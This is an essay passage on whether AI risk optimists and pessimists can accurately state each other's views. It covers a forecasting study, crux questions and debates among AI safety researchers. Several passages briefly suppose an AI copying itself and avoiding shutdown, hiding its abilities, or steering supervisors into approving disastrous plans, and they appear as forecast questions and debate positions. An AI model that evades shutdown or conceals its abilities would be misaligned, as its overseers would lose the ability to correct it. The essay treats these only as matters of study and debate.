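Five optimists raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. Some of the increases came from engaging with the other side. One optimist went from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about a dangerous period in which AIs are gaining control but have not yet clearly surpassed people. Another, who ended at 2%, took instrumental convergence more seriously after a discussion, then lowered their estimate because regulation seemed likely to slow the technology.

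The optimist who started at 0.000001% first raised the estimate for a purely logical reason. This person thought there was about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change the estimate, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. Someone who expects, on average, to raise an estimate later should raise it now, so the optimist multiplied the figure by ten. The optimist later multiplied it by ten again, but admitted that this second increase had very little logic behind it.

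Adversarial collaborations often end without anyone changing sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in one, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

### Cruxes and the value of information

The researchers wanted to know what would change the participants' minds if they understood each other and still disagreed. A crux is ordinarily any event that would change someone's mind, however unlikely. The researchers looked for questions whose answers would change people's estimates the most *on average*, so the events had to be reasonably likely as well as have a large effect. Almost all the questions had to have an answer by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the group made forecasts on 33 of the best, spending ten minutes or less on each.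 Four questions received forecasts that took about an hour each.

Rosenberg and colleagues explain their measure, the *value of information*, with an imaginary forecaster called Alice. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and the chance that by 2030 an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down at 35%. If an AI does show this, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to 15.7% if none does, because the two possible estimates, weighted by likelihood, have to average her present 20% (0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20).

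The measure uses logarithms, so that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than a move from 15% to 18%. For each possible answer, it calculates how much better Alice would expect her new estimate to score than her old one:

- If the AI shows the ability: 0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80) ≈ 0.0080
- If it doesn't: 0.157 × log(0.157/0.20) + 0.843 × log(0.843/0.80) ≈ 0.0027

The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045. If an oracle told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen, the value would be 0.2 × log(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.217. The question about self-copying AI is worth about 2% of that, which is similar to the value of the pessimists' best questions for a typical pessimist.

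Learning the answers to several commonly debated questions would have had no value for the median member of either group. These questions included whether the American economy would grow unusually fast before 2030 and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before release.

The question expected to bring the two sides closest together resembled Alice's. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median optimist gave this a 1% chance and the median pessimist 25%.

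The answer would make only a modest difference to a typical pair, Blake at 0.2% and Yael, a pessimist, at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, leaving them about 30 points apart. If it did not, Yael would fall to 19.4%, leaving them about 19 points apart. Since both thought the second outcome more likely, they could expect to end up roughly one point closer. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, learning the answer would remove about 5% of their disagreement. Most of the expected agreement would come from pessimists lowering their estimates if METR did not find the abilities.

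For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For optimists this meant superforecasters becoming much more worried, and for pessimists it meant at least three of five named alignment researchers halving their estimates of the risk. The optimists had learned to list the alignment researchers' arguments but gave no weight to their judgement, and the same news about these researchers would not move the median optimist at all. Gus, an optimist, explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they were not convincing now, a change in their views might not matter either.

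But people may not be good at predicting what would change their minds. The pessimists often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because politicians and the public were paying attention. Their forecasts also depended on how long they thought. One question concerned two AI accidents, the second deadlier than the first. In quick forecasts, the median pessimist said such accidents would raise the risk to 37%, but after about an hour's thought the figure was 17%, lower than the estimate for a future without the accidents. Perhaps some had realised that governments would react.

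### What the researchers thought was left

The optimists, like the pessimists, thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The median probabilities were 90% for the optimists and 88% for the pessimists. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These were extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in human well-being.

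| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Pessimists' median | Optimists' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

(Medians of separate answers need not add up to 100%.)

The groups' expectations of trouble from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, but the pessimists expected it this century and the optimists spread it over the whole period. The median pessimist expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median optimist by 2450. Part of the gap between the groups therefore comes from the deadline in the question, but not all of it, because the pessimists still thought extinction this century far more likely. The groups also differed widely when the researchers set a threshold lower than extinction. The median pessimist gave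 a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median optimist gave 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences that go beyond AI. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The optimists started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The pessimists started from what happened to large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continent. Pessimists were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

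A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this is a difference in worldview only if pessimists reason the same way about other subjects. If they trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another commenter offered a more innocent explanation, that people who predict a break with the past cannot point to precedents and so have to use theory, whatever kind of argument they usually prefer. The study covered only AI, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

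### How close this came to a real test

The study's central claim about understanding rests mainly on the two lists of arguments, which are much weaker evidence than a blind test would have been. Nobody had to guess who had written what. The researchers knew which side each answer came from, and they sorted the answers and judged the similarity of the lists themselves. They had designed the study partly to find out whether misunderstanding explained the gap, but they describe the evidence against that explanation as "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion.

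The calls came closer to Rogers's rule, which requires the holder of a view to accept the summary, because participants restated positions to the people who held them. But the researchers do not report how often those people were satisfied with the summaries. The researchers had also looked for people who were collaborative and good at explaining themselves, so the participants were probably better at summarising the other side than most optimists and pessimists would be.

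Pooling the answers may make each group look better informed than its individual members were, whereas a judge in an ideological Turing test would assess each person separately. Each person named three arguments, so eleven people could cover six or eight between them even if none of them knew the whole case. For example, instrumental convergence is on the optimists' list, but the report illustrates it with answers from only Blake and Eve.

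The survey also asked participants only for arguments they had been reading for eight weeks. The forecasts suggest that applying those arguments to something new would have been much harder. Ume, a pessimist at 60%, would have dropped to 3% if METR found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, though most people would expect this to make a pessimist more worried. Ume reasoned that a dangerous AI with these abilities would probably hide them, so one that showed them openly would most likely be on our side. If an optimist gave this answer in a blind test, other pessimists might think the optimist was only pretending to be one of them.

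Pessimists were just as divided about economic growth. Six of the eleven thought that a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15% would be a sign of lower risk, and five thought the opposite. Stella's estimate of the risk would fall to 1%, because such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI. Vincent's would rise to 60%, because it would show that such AI existed. Since pessimists can disagree this much, someone imitating them on a new question has to choose whose view to give.

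Even so, the study is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint about the tournament, that optimists are calm because they haven't heard the arguments. The optimists in the study had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could list most of the pessimists' main reasons, but still put the risk at around one in a thousand. The study also suggests that someone like Anna could learn the outline of the other side's case in weeks, rather than another ten years, with a reading list and someone to argue with.

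The study is weaker evidence of what would happen if optimists in general read further. In Trammell's account, sceptics know little about an argument because they stop reading when it seems implausible. The institute persuaded eleven sceptics to keep reading, but it chose people whose estimates had stayed below 1% through months of a tournament designed to encourage persuasion. People who were easily persuaded by the arguments might already have raised their estimates above 1%, which would have made them ineligible.

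The institute could have run something close to a blind test with the answers it collected. It had asked every participant for the best arguments on both sides, so it had both genuine entries and imitations, much as Libresco's tests did. It could have removed names and phrases such as "risk-skeptic team", then asked the eleven pessimists which accounts of the case for worry came from their own side. If each had judged every answer except their own, they would have given 121 verdicts on the optimists' imitations and 110 on the pessimists' answers. The answers were short, and eleven judges are too few to detect a small difference, but the pessimists could still have said whether "super-sentience" sounded like a term their own side would use.

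## Informal attempts to state the other side's view of AI risk

Outside the institute's study, people in the dispute have tried to state each other's views in transcripts, podcasts and essays. The person being described often replies, so readers can see which sentences that person accepts and which they correct. Most of these exchanges were between people who took an AI catastrophe seriously but disagreed about how likely it was or what might prevent it. Few were between pessimists and optimists.

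### Ngo and Shah summarise Yudkowsky

In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, hosted a series of written conversations between him and other researchers. The first was with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looked very difficult but hoped that people would never face the hardest version of the problem, because AIs would be doing most of the work by then.

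After the first session, Ngo wrote a summary of both positions and Yudkowsky commented on it line by line; the transcript of their discussion includes the drafts. Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky thinks whoever first builds an AI with general, human-like abilities must do three things to avoid catastrophe: align it to some extent, stop short of the level at which their alignment methods fail, and use it for some drastic act that prevents everyone else from going further. Ngo added that, in Yudkowsky's view, these methods "will not be good enough".

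Yudkowsky replied that they "are not presently on course to be good enough" and that Ngo's wording amounted to lying down and dying. Ngo tried "will be very far from adequate", and Yudkowsky again objected to "will". He said he was predicting what would happen if people carried on roughly as they were, and that they could still do something else. Ngo added "on our current trajectory", and Yudkowsky agreed that this fixed the problem.

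One sentence took two revisions to get right, and the revisions changed its meaning. Someone who thinks failure is certain whatever people do has no reason to work on the problem or to argue with anyone about it. An optimist who imitated Yudkowsky as a fatalist would capture his pessimism but misrepresent what he is trying to do.

Ngo's summary also said that Yudkowsky saw a deep connection between "solving intellectual problems" and taking over the world. Yudkowsky replied that intellectual problems are not special, and that chipping flint handaxes has the same connection by default if the learner picks it up in a very general way. Ngo had introduced the category himself during the conversation, when he suggested that an AI limited to intellectual problems might be safer than one that acts in the world. Yudkowsky had rejected that distinction, but Ngo still attributed to him a view that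 depended on it.

Ngo also tried to say what Yudkowsky would expect in a case they had not settled, which is closer to what an imitator has to do under questioning. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he predicted that AIs would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research before the trend he was describing ended, and added that Yudkowsky didn't seem to agree. Yudkowsky replied "Eh?" and said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous and then unproven conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ended. Anyone who relied on Ngo's version would wrongly count such a proof as a failed prediction of Yudkowsky's.

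In November the researcher Rohin Shah drafted a summary of the same debate for his *Alignment Newsletter* and sent it to both men to check. Their replies appear in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Shah's draft gave a rough version of what it called Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky asked people to stop using that phrase, because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions and would have emphasised other things to someone else. Shah accepted this but still wanted to know whether Yudkowsky would change his mind if someone refuted the argument, or whether he had several others that supported the same conclusion. An imitator also needs to know how much a person's view depends on each argument, which a list of the arguments does not show.

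Some of Shah's mistakes made Yudkowsky sound more moderate than he is. Ngo had suggested that fairly narrow AI systems might save the world by doing better alignment research. Shah described Yudkowsky as finding this "plausible" but unlikely. Yudkowsky said it was "just not plausible", because any system capable of such work would already be dangerous, and asking for a safe one was like asking for "nonwet water". Shah explained that he had taken "plausible" from Yudkowsky, who had described the idea as one of the more plausible miracles available. Shah's description left out that Yudkowsky thought it would take a miracle.

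Shah also wrote that Yudkowsky would see an AI that only states plans, without carrying them out, as perhaps a small improvement. Yudkowsky saw no significant improvement. He argued that any plans people could follow to save the world would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and that an AI with weaker plans would be no more useful than a rock. Shah was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about measures of this kind, which may have influenced his summary. Ngo's fatalistic sentence erred in the opposite direction, though, so the two summaries do not show a consistent bias.

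Ngo also had corrections. Shah's summary attributed to him the view that narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out the helpful plans and not the harmful ones. Ngo didn't endorse this, since he thought plenty of people would be willing to use such systems destructively. He also objected to the word "narrow", because he had meant to include quite general systems that merely answer questions. Although Shah knew the field well and was trying to be fair to both men, each of them found sentences he would not have written. Shah revised the summary before publishing it.

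These exchanges come close to meeting Carl Rogers's rule that the holder of a view must accept the restatement of it, but they also show a weakness in the rule. When Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky roughly endorsed his summary, Yudkowsky mentioned his comments on the phrasing and then explained why talking might not be enough. People who disagreed with him reminded him of inventors of perpetual motion machines, who respond to each refutation with a more complicated design. He thought those who disagreed would need something like homework exercises to see the general pattern, but he did not know which exercises to set.

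A judge who believes real understanding would bring agreement will be reluctant to pass anyone who still disagrees. Yudkowsky was not that strict about individual sentences, but he clearly thought getting them right was the easy part. Ngo partly agreed. In a later comment quoted in the log of Shah and Yudkowsky, he told Yudkowsky that "you have the abstraction in your head, and I don't". Ngo suspected that the abstraction might be too vague to predict anything. He asked for advance predictions based on it, which would give him some reason to trust it even though he hadn't mastered it.

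### How Yudkowsky described his opponents

Yudkowsky also described the people he was arguing with, usually by explaining where he thought they had gone wrong. Early in the first conversation, he said that people who think alignment is easy often have a particular method in mind and have overlooked a difficulty in one of its steps. Ngo replied that he had no such method, that he was uncertain across a wide range of possibilities, and that he thought the past decade's evidence pointed towards an easier problem.

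Later, Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo wanted bold advance predictions because he had been brought up to think that every respectable theory makes them. Ngo rejected this too, saying he wanted predictions because they help distinguish a precise idea from an evocative metaphor. He asked Yudkowsky to assume he was "at least making a more interesting error than that".

Yudkowsky offered Shah a general theory of optimism about AI risk. In his view, optimists describe future AI so abstractly that they can picture a different system depending on the question. When asked how powerful it is, they imagine an AI that hands people the recipes for molecular factories, but when asked how safe it is, they imagine one that gives a mathematician a hint.

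Some optimists may well reason like this, but none would offer it as a reason for optimism, so an imitator who wrote it down would immediately fail the test. People who have spent years refuting a view may have a detailed theory of why others hold it, and this can feel like understanding the view as its holders do. Anna has been giving quick answers for ten years and could easily confuse the two.

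### Christiano and Alfour look for a crux

Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center, and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, talked on Slack on 11 December 2022. Conjecture published the transcript with a summary. Both men were worried, but Alfour was more pessimistic. For example, Christiano expected AI companies to devote 5 to 50% of their investment to alignment, while Alfour expected 1 to 5%.

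Christiano began by guessing that Alfour knew his view better than he knew Alfour's. Much of their conversation was about a scheme in which one AI proposes actions and a second helps people judge them. Alfour imagined the first AI learning to think years ahead while its supervisors could judge plans only a day ahead, so that they would approve a disastrous plan. Christiano asked how the first AI would acquire this ability without the second acquiring it too. He said he would try to explain why any mechanism Alfour proposed could help the second AI as well.

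Alfour said he would name a mechanism and then predict Christiano's reply. He suggested training the AI on increasingly complicated real-world tasks until it could invent new ways of thinking for itself, but then gave up on the prediction, saying "I am not sure I can predict your answer, sorry". Christiano had just told him what form the answer would take, and soon afterwards asked why the supervisor would not benefit from the same process.

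Alfour's apparent failure to extend an opponent's view by one step may be partly due to the circumstances. He was typing in real time to someone whose speed he had just remarked on, and he later mentioned that he was tired. With an hour to think, he might have managed it easily. He also then asked many questions about how the two AIs would learn, and restated the set-up until Christiano had only one main clarification to make.

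Christiano did better in the other direction, though only on one point. Near the end he said he thought he understood one crux, which was Alfour's fear that even an AI system aligned in Christiano's sense would become part of a larger and smarter system that nobody had aligned. Alfour put a tick beside this. He also ticked Christiano's restatement of why tools for reading an AI's internal workings would not help, but then amended it. Christiano had described thinking spread across many AI systems, while Alfour thought a single system interacting with its surroundings could be enough.

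Those two ticks are among the clearest cases of anyone in the dispute meeting Rogers's rule. But Christiano said he had no clear picture of the rest of his disagreement with Alfour, and they left several threads unfinished.

The conversation also showed that pessimists can have a poor understanding of each other's views. Christiano asked whether Alfour's worry was the same as the "sharp left turn", the term Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others use for a sudden change in an AI's abilities that would defeat existing alignment methods. Alfour said he could not speak for them. His understanding, which he called "bad", was that their early discussions were mostly about hardware improvements, whereas he expected trouble to start elsewhere.

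Alfour is a pessimist and would surely pass as one, but he might well fail a test that asked him to answer as Yudkowsky. Shah's sentence about a "plausible" but unlikely rescue misstated Yudkowsky's view, but a panel of other pessimists might have accepted it in a blind test.

### An intern's reconstruction of Conjecture's strategy

While an intern at Conjecture in the summer of 2023, Alexandre Variengien wrote an account of the organisation's vision as an attempt to pass an ideological Turing test, and shared it with the staff. LessWrong dates the public version, *My guess at Conjecture's vision*, to 6 February 2024. The vision he described depends on international rules strict enough that developers could take expensive safety measures without losing to a rival who skipped them.

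Variengien published the document after positive feedback from people at Conjecture, who held the view themselves. This is a looser form of Rogers's rule than Yudkowsky's line-by-line corrections, because readers can like a document and still disagree with parts of it. The Conjecture readers also knew that a colleague had written it, and they had reason to be encouraging.

Variengien had spent months with the people he was describing, as Harry Collins did with the physicists, and the result is some support for immersion as a way of learning a view. It is little evidence about whether an opponent could do as well, because someone who takes an internship at an AI safety company probably shares many of its concerns already.

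### Shapira rehearses Hanson

Liron Shapira, who hosts the AI risk podcast *Doom Debates*, tried to state the opposing camp's view. Shapira puts the chance of doom at around 50% and says in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* that Robin Hanson puts it below 1%.

Before debating Hanson in July 2024, Shapira studied his writings and interviews and then spent 93 minutes arguing as Hanson would. The description of the episode, Doom Debates' *Robin Hanson debate prep* (2024), calls this an ideological Turing test and says that being able to argue for a position "proves that you understand it". Shapira's opponent, David Xu, was a fellow pessimist who argued the pessimists' side, so nobody who shared Hanson's view questioned or judged Shapira. By the standards of Caplan's chat room, the exercise was only a rehearsal for an ideological Turing test.

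The debate gave Shapira a rough check on his understanding of Hanson, because he could compare the answers he expected with the ones Hanson gave. Shapira (2024), in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, writes that the rehearsal "wasn't quite enough" to anticipate Hanson's answers fully, though by then he had read nearly everything Hanson had written about AI doom. He says he can usually absorb a guest's position quickly, because most guests have only a few connected beliefs and are working out their answers on the spot. But Hanson had a large network of beliefs that supported each other, and each question led to another part of it.

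Culture seems to be the subject that puzzled Shapira most. He thinks humans dominate other animals because of their general intelligence, and that a machine with much more of it would dominate humans. Hanson argued that humans' ability to copy useful behaviour from each other set them apart. He thought a brain a quarter of the size might have done as well if it had the features that support culture. Shapira called part of this "pretty surprising" and wrote that he could not see how better copying would ever turn apes into scientists.

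This disagreement affects the rest of Hanson's views on AI. If human power comes from many people accumulating and spreading innovations, there may be no single quantity called intelligence for an AI developer to increase, and growth should come from the whole economy rather than one machine. An imitator who knew only Hanson's conclusions (slow progress, a low risk, many AIs that keep each other in check) could still give the wrong answer when asked why humans are more powerful than apes.

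During the debate, Shapira asked Hanson whether it was fair to say that Hanson was bad at noticing huge disruptions in advance but would mostly be right, because they are rare. Hanson agreed that change had mostly been steady. But he added that past accelerations had been visible as they began, so people who tracked the right statistics could follow the next one as it happened. Shapira's summary left out this point, which is what makes the method seem safe to Hanson.

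Hanson had trouble with Shapira's view as well. Shapira fears that people will ask a very capable AI for a plan and start it with one keystroke, and that the plan will then run out of control. Hanson said he was "really failing to understand" the worry and asked whether it was mainly that people might get bad advice from AI advisers. Shapira said this was not a good characterisation, because it suggested that a person would slowly consider the advice. Hanson then suggested that the worry was about people authorising bad projects on an AI's recommendation. Shapira replied that the authorisation was a trivial step and that the danger was in what the AI did afterwards.

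Hanson had debated Yudkowsky on the same questions in 2008, so he had known the pessimists' case for at least sixteen years. His difficulty could mean that those years had not taught him how the worry looks to people who hold it. He may also have understood it and been pressing Shapira to explain how an unhelpful adviser could cause a catastrophe. People in a debate restate each other's views partly to expose weaknesses in them, so a debate is a poor place to measure understanding.

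Speed matters too. Shapira later spent five hours reviewing the two-hour recording and thought he listened about twice as closely as he had during the debate. If that is typical, some people who understand a view will fail under live questioning because they cannot recall it quickly enough.

In his later analysis, Shapira makes further guesses about what Hanson would say. For example, he thinks that if pressed on whether human ratings can train a superintelligent AI safely, Hanson would answer that people will improve the method step by step. A guess like this would make a good small test if the imitator wrote it down before a debate. Readers who share the opponent's view could then compare the predicted and real answers, both unlabeled, and say which was which.

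### Essays and joint statements

In the November 2025 essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the company Mechanize, complained that pessimists have no standard argument. They responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to one, and objected that its claims rest on theory and parables rather than evidence that could prove them wrong. Some pessimists replied that the essay misdescribed their view.

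Both complaints can be fair, since an optimist who answers one pessimist's argument will seem to other pessimists to have missed the point. Critics who answer only Yudkowsky face the same problem, because he refuses to name a main argument. But the essay was a rebuttal, and its readers knew who had written it and why, so accusations of misrepresentation are weak evidence that its three authors would fail a blind test.

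The other text was a joint statement in which two groups listed points they agreed on. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to earlier inventions such as electricity and expects its effects to spread over decades. One point of agreement was that AI would not be a normal technology if developers soon built and released a system with fully general human abilities.

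Both groups had to accept every sentence of the statement, a stricter check than most summaries in this dispute have faced. But the sentences were about the world, not about the other group. Two people can agree that alignment is unsolved even if neither can explain why the other is calm or alarmed about it. The statement narrows the dispute and corrects some false impressions of what each side denies, but it is not evidence that either group could imitate the other.

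### The missing blind test

In all of these attempts, the judges knew who had written each summary, and nobody mixed in genuine statements from the other side for comparison. Yudkowsky might have corrected a close colleague's summary just as heavily as he corrected Ngo's.

LessWrong's list of posts about the test includes the results on vegetarianism, reports from people who tried the exercise as a game or at a meetup, and a 2025 attempt about effective altruism, the movement to do good as efficiently as possible. No title on the list describes a blind test in which AI risk optimists and pessimists imitate each other. Someone may have run one elsewhere, but the best-documented exchanges in the dispute all rely on weaker methods. This gap matters because a pass by Anna would mean much more if other pessimists, and some optimists, had taken the same test.

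The table lists the attempts by how far apart the two views were and which standard of passing they met.

| Attempt | Distance between the views | Who judged, and the reply | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo summarises Yudkowsky, 2021 | Degrees of worry | Yudkowsky accepted one sentence after two revisions and corrected others | Rogers's rule, in part |
| Shah summarises Yudkowsky and Ngo, 2021 | Degrees of worry | Both corrected him, and he revised the text | Rogers's rule, in part |
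| Christiano restates Alfour, 2022 | Degrees of worry | Alfour ticked two restatements and amended one | Rogers's rule, for one crux |
| Alfour predicts Christiano, 2022 | Degrees of worry | Alfour gave up on the prediction | None |
| Variengien describes Conjecture, 2023–24 | Probably small | Conjecture gave positive feedback | Rogers's rule, loosely |
| Shapira rehearses Hanson, 2024 | Pessimist and optimist | No optimist judged, and the real Hanson differed | None |
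| Shapira and Hanson restate each other, 2024 | Pessimist and optimist | Hanson accepted part of Shapira's summary, and Shapira rejected Hanson's | Rogers's rule, in small part |
| Mechanize's founders answer Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Optimists and pessimists | Some pessimists said the essay misdescribed them | None |
| Joint statement on *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025 | Wide | Both groups accepted every point | Agreement on shared claims only |

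## What failing the test shows

None of the people who tried to state each other's views on AI risk got everything right, and all of them went on disagreeing. John Stuart Mill would have objected, because he held that someone who doesn't know the other side's reasons has no ground for preferring either opinion and should suspend judgement. By that rule, if Anna, a pessimist, failed a test on the optimists' views, she would have to suspend judgement until she had read more.

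The rule is harsh, and it applies only if she failed because she didn't know the reasons. Many failures have other causes. Soon after proposing the test, Caplan (2011) listed what would make him fail as a liberal. He said he was bad at faking moods such as ambivalence and angst. He also had a poor ear for how a subculture talks, and thought a 1930s liberal would in some ways be easier for him to imitate than a present-day one. When a question asked for arguments, he tended to get carried away and forget that it was partly a check on what liberals take for granted. Only this last weakness has much to do with understanding, since what people take for granted is part of their view. Judges also reject many real believers, so a failure may be the judges' mistake.

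### Imitating opponents or improving their arguments

Rob Bensinger (2022), who has helped edit Nate Soares's essays on AI risk, wants people to put more effort into passing each other's ideological Turing tests (ITTs). In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, he writes that arguments should mostly be organised around learning about the subject, trying to pass these tests and looking for cruxes. He thinks steelmanning, or answering the strongest version of an opposing argument one can construct, is useful only now and then.

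His main reason is that what a person believes is a question of fact. Suppose an optimist tells Anna that AI will not kill anyone because chatbots have no desires. She finds this weak, so she instead answers a better argument, that developers will notice dangerous behaviour and correct it in time. She learns nothing about what the optimist thinks, and the optimist does not hear what was wrong with the original argument.

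Bensinger quotes two people who dislike having their arguments steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky thinks steelmanning is for people who have heard only a garbled popular version of an idea and want to guess what a sensible person might have meant by it. He thinks people talking to someone they respect should mostly try to pass that person's test.

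Bensinger's standard is less strict than Caplan's. He wants people to describe an opponent's beliefs and reasoning correctly, even if they can't copy the opponent's jargon or speech patterns. Caplan's poor ear for these would not count as a failure. Organisers could apply Bensinger's standard by editing every entry into the same neutral style, much as they did for Harry Collins's first test on gravitational waves.

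Zack M. Davis (2024) replied in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* that Bensinger had it backwards. An imitator has to model someone else's model of the world, and Davis would usually rather study the world itself. He admits that he could not pass as a believer in Islam or in extrasensory perception. He regards this as a real gap in his understanding but is content to leave it, because he already has strong reasons to doubt that minds are a basic ingredient of reality and doesn't have time to find out why other people think they are.

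Davis also doesn't want critics to have to pass his test before they criticise him, since that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes. He thinks steelmanning comes naturally to anyone who wants the truth. If a criticism of his ideas is faulty but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, he wants to address the repaired version. Programmers do the same when they accept a colleague's suggestion with changes. Davis quotes Steven Kaas's 2008 advice that if you want to produce truth, "you will fix your opponents' arguments for them".

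In the comments on Davis's post, one reader asked how anyone could improve an argument without understanding it. Davis answered that understanding comes in degrees, and that he can often follow a comment well enough to learn something from it even though he could never have written it himself.

Another reader explained why this may not be enough. A person may hold a view for five reasons but write down only two, because one seems too obvious and the others are too subtle or slipped their mind. Someone who then improves the two written reasons may unknowingly produce a weaker argument than the original. The optimists in the 2023 study would have run this risk, because their list of the pessimists' arguments left out the first one on the pessimists' own list.

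Davis accepts that some people who think they are steelmanning make the argument worse, and he would want them to try imitation first. He would also be alarmed if he debated a believer in extrasensory perception and couldn't state the belief any better afterwards. So he and Bensinger disagree mainly about how often ordinary people in ordinary arguments need the test. If Anna still couldn't say what optimists think after arguing with them for ten years, at least on paper, both men would have reason to worry.

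### Whether Davis's exemption covers AI risk

Davis can ignore the details of extrasensory perception because his reasons for rejecting it don't depend on them. An expert on AI risk could justifiably ignore the details of the other side's view only with equally strong grounds for dismissing it, and people in the dispute do offer some.

Optimists can appeal to humanity's long record of survival, but pessimists deny that it is a good guide to a technology without precedent. Some critics also argue that talk of extinction distracts from other serious problems. *Munk AI debate*, a pessimist's commentary on a public debate held in 2023, objects that this argument assumes the risk is small, which is the point in dispute. Nobody would need to think about a minute chance of extinction, but if the chance within 50 years is above 10%, as the writer believes, it deserves attention even if other problems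 get less.

Pessimists have general grounds too. In an essay on other researchers' plans for aligning AI, Soares argues that most of them neglect the "sharp left turn" that he expects to defeat existing alignment methods. If he is right, a plan that ignores this will fail whatever its other merits, and he can reject it without knowing it as well as its inventor does. He warns that the researchers in his imaginary dialogues are not the real ones and that he has probably misunderstood some of the proposals. Davis could hardly object to that. But many optimists don't expect a sharp left turn, so Soares can't use it to dismiss their views without knowing why they don't expect one.

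A lack of successful predictions is a more neutral reason to remain unpersuaded by a theory, and Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on this point. People can reasonably decline to give more credence to a theory without such predictions, even if they couldn't explain the theory themselves. But this only justifies keeping their existing estimate of the risk, and the two camps disagree about what a sensible starting estimate would be.

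Davis's preference for steelmanning does point to a danger that no imitation test would detect. A commenter on *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a 2025 LessWrong post, thinks Yudkowsky's institute became overconfident because from 2006 to 2008 it kept rebutting optimists' bad arguments instead of inventing better ones. The commenter thinks optimists have made the same mistake, though less badly. There is no evidence that inventing better arguments would have changed the institute's mind. But if the optimists' real arguments were as bad as the commenter believes, the institute's staff could have imitated them perfectly and still not have known the best case for optimism.

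### Views with many versions

Critics can also fail because the view they reject comes in too many forms. The scientific consensus on climate change is one position, which its opponents could learn from a textbook. Those opponents variously believe that carbon dioxide doesn't warm the planet, that humans are not responsible for the increase, that warming will do more good than harm, or that it is too late to act. A scientist may know enough to reject every one of these views but might well fail to pass as someone who holds any of them, because she doesn't know which authors each group trusts or how its members answer one another.

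One of Noah Smith's readers made a similar point about UFOs. A believer can imitate a sceptic by saying that nobody has produced good evidence, but a sceptic has to learn the believers' explanations one by one. In such cases, the people who are right may do worse on the test.

Both sides of the AI risk dispute face opponents whose arguments vary. Barnett and colleagues could find no standard argument for pessimism to answer. *Munk AI debate* needed separate lists of possible cruxes for Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, although the two had argued on the same side. So neither side can treat the variety of its opponents' arguments as a sign that it is right.

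Variety within a side can also make a test easier to pass, as one of Ampersand's commenters suggested about Brennan's test. Judges who read only a few paragraphs may take an imitator with unfamiliar views for another sort of optimist. Under long questioning, though, the imitator has to stick to one version of optimism and know it thoroughly.

If organisers let Anna choose any well-known optimist to imitate and she still failed, variety would not excuse her.

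### Smith's criticism

In his 2014 criticism, Smith argued that imitators could pass without understanding, because an ideology has a limited stock of questions and answers. His example was Austrian economics, a free-market school that tries to derive much of the subject from the axiom that humans act. If asked why anyone must accept this axiom, he could copy an answer from the website of the Mises Institute, which promotes the school, even though the answer made no sense to him. He thought a judge might well find him more convincing than a real adherent who had memorised less of the website. If so, failing on standard questions may show only that someone has not memorised the standard answers.

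Smith also complained that people rarely run the test and instead tell an opponent in public that he could never pass it. Smith took this as a demand that the opponent adopt the speaker's terms, and perhaps some of their premises, before the argument starts. He compared it to asking for a handicap, and thought people often learn more from each other when both sides argue in their own terms.

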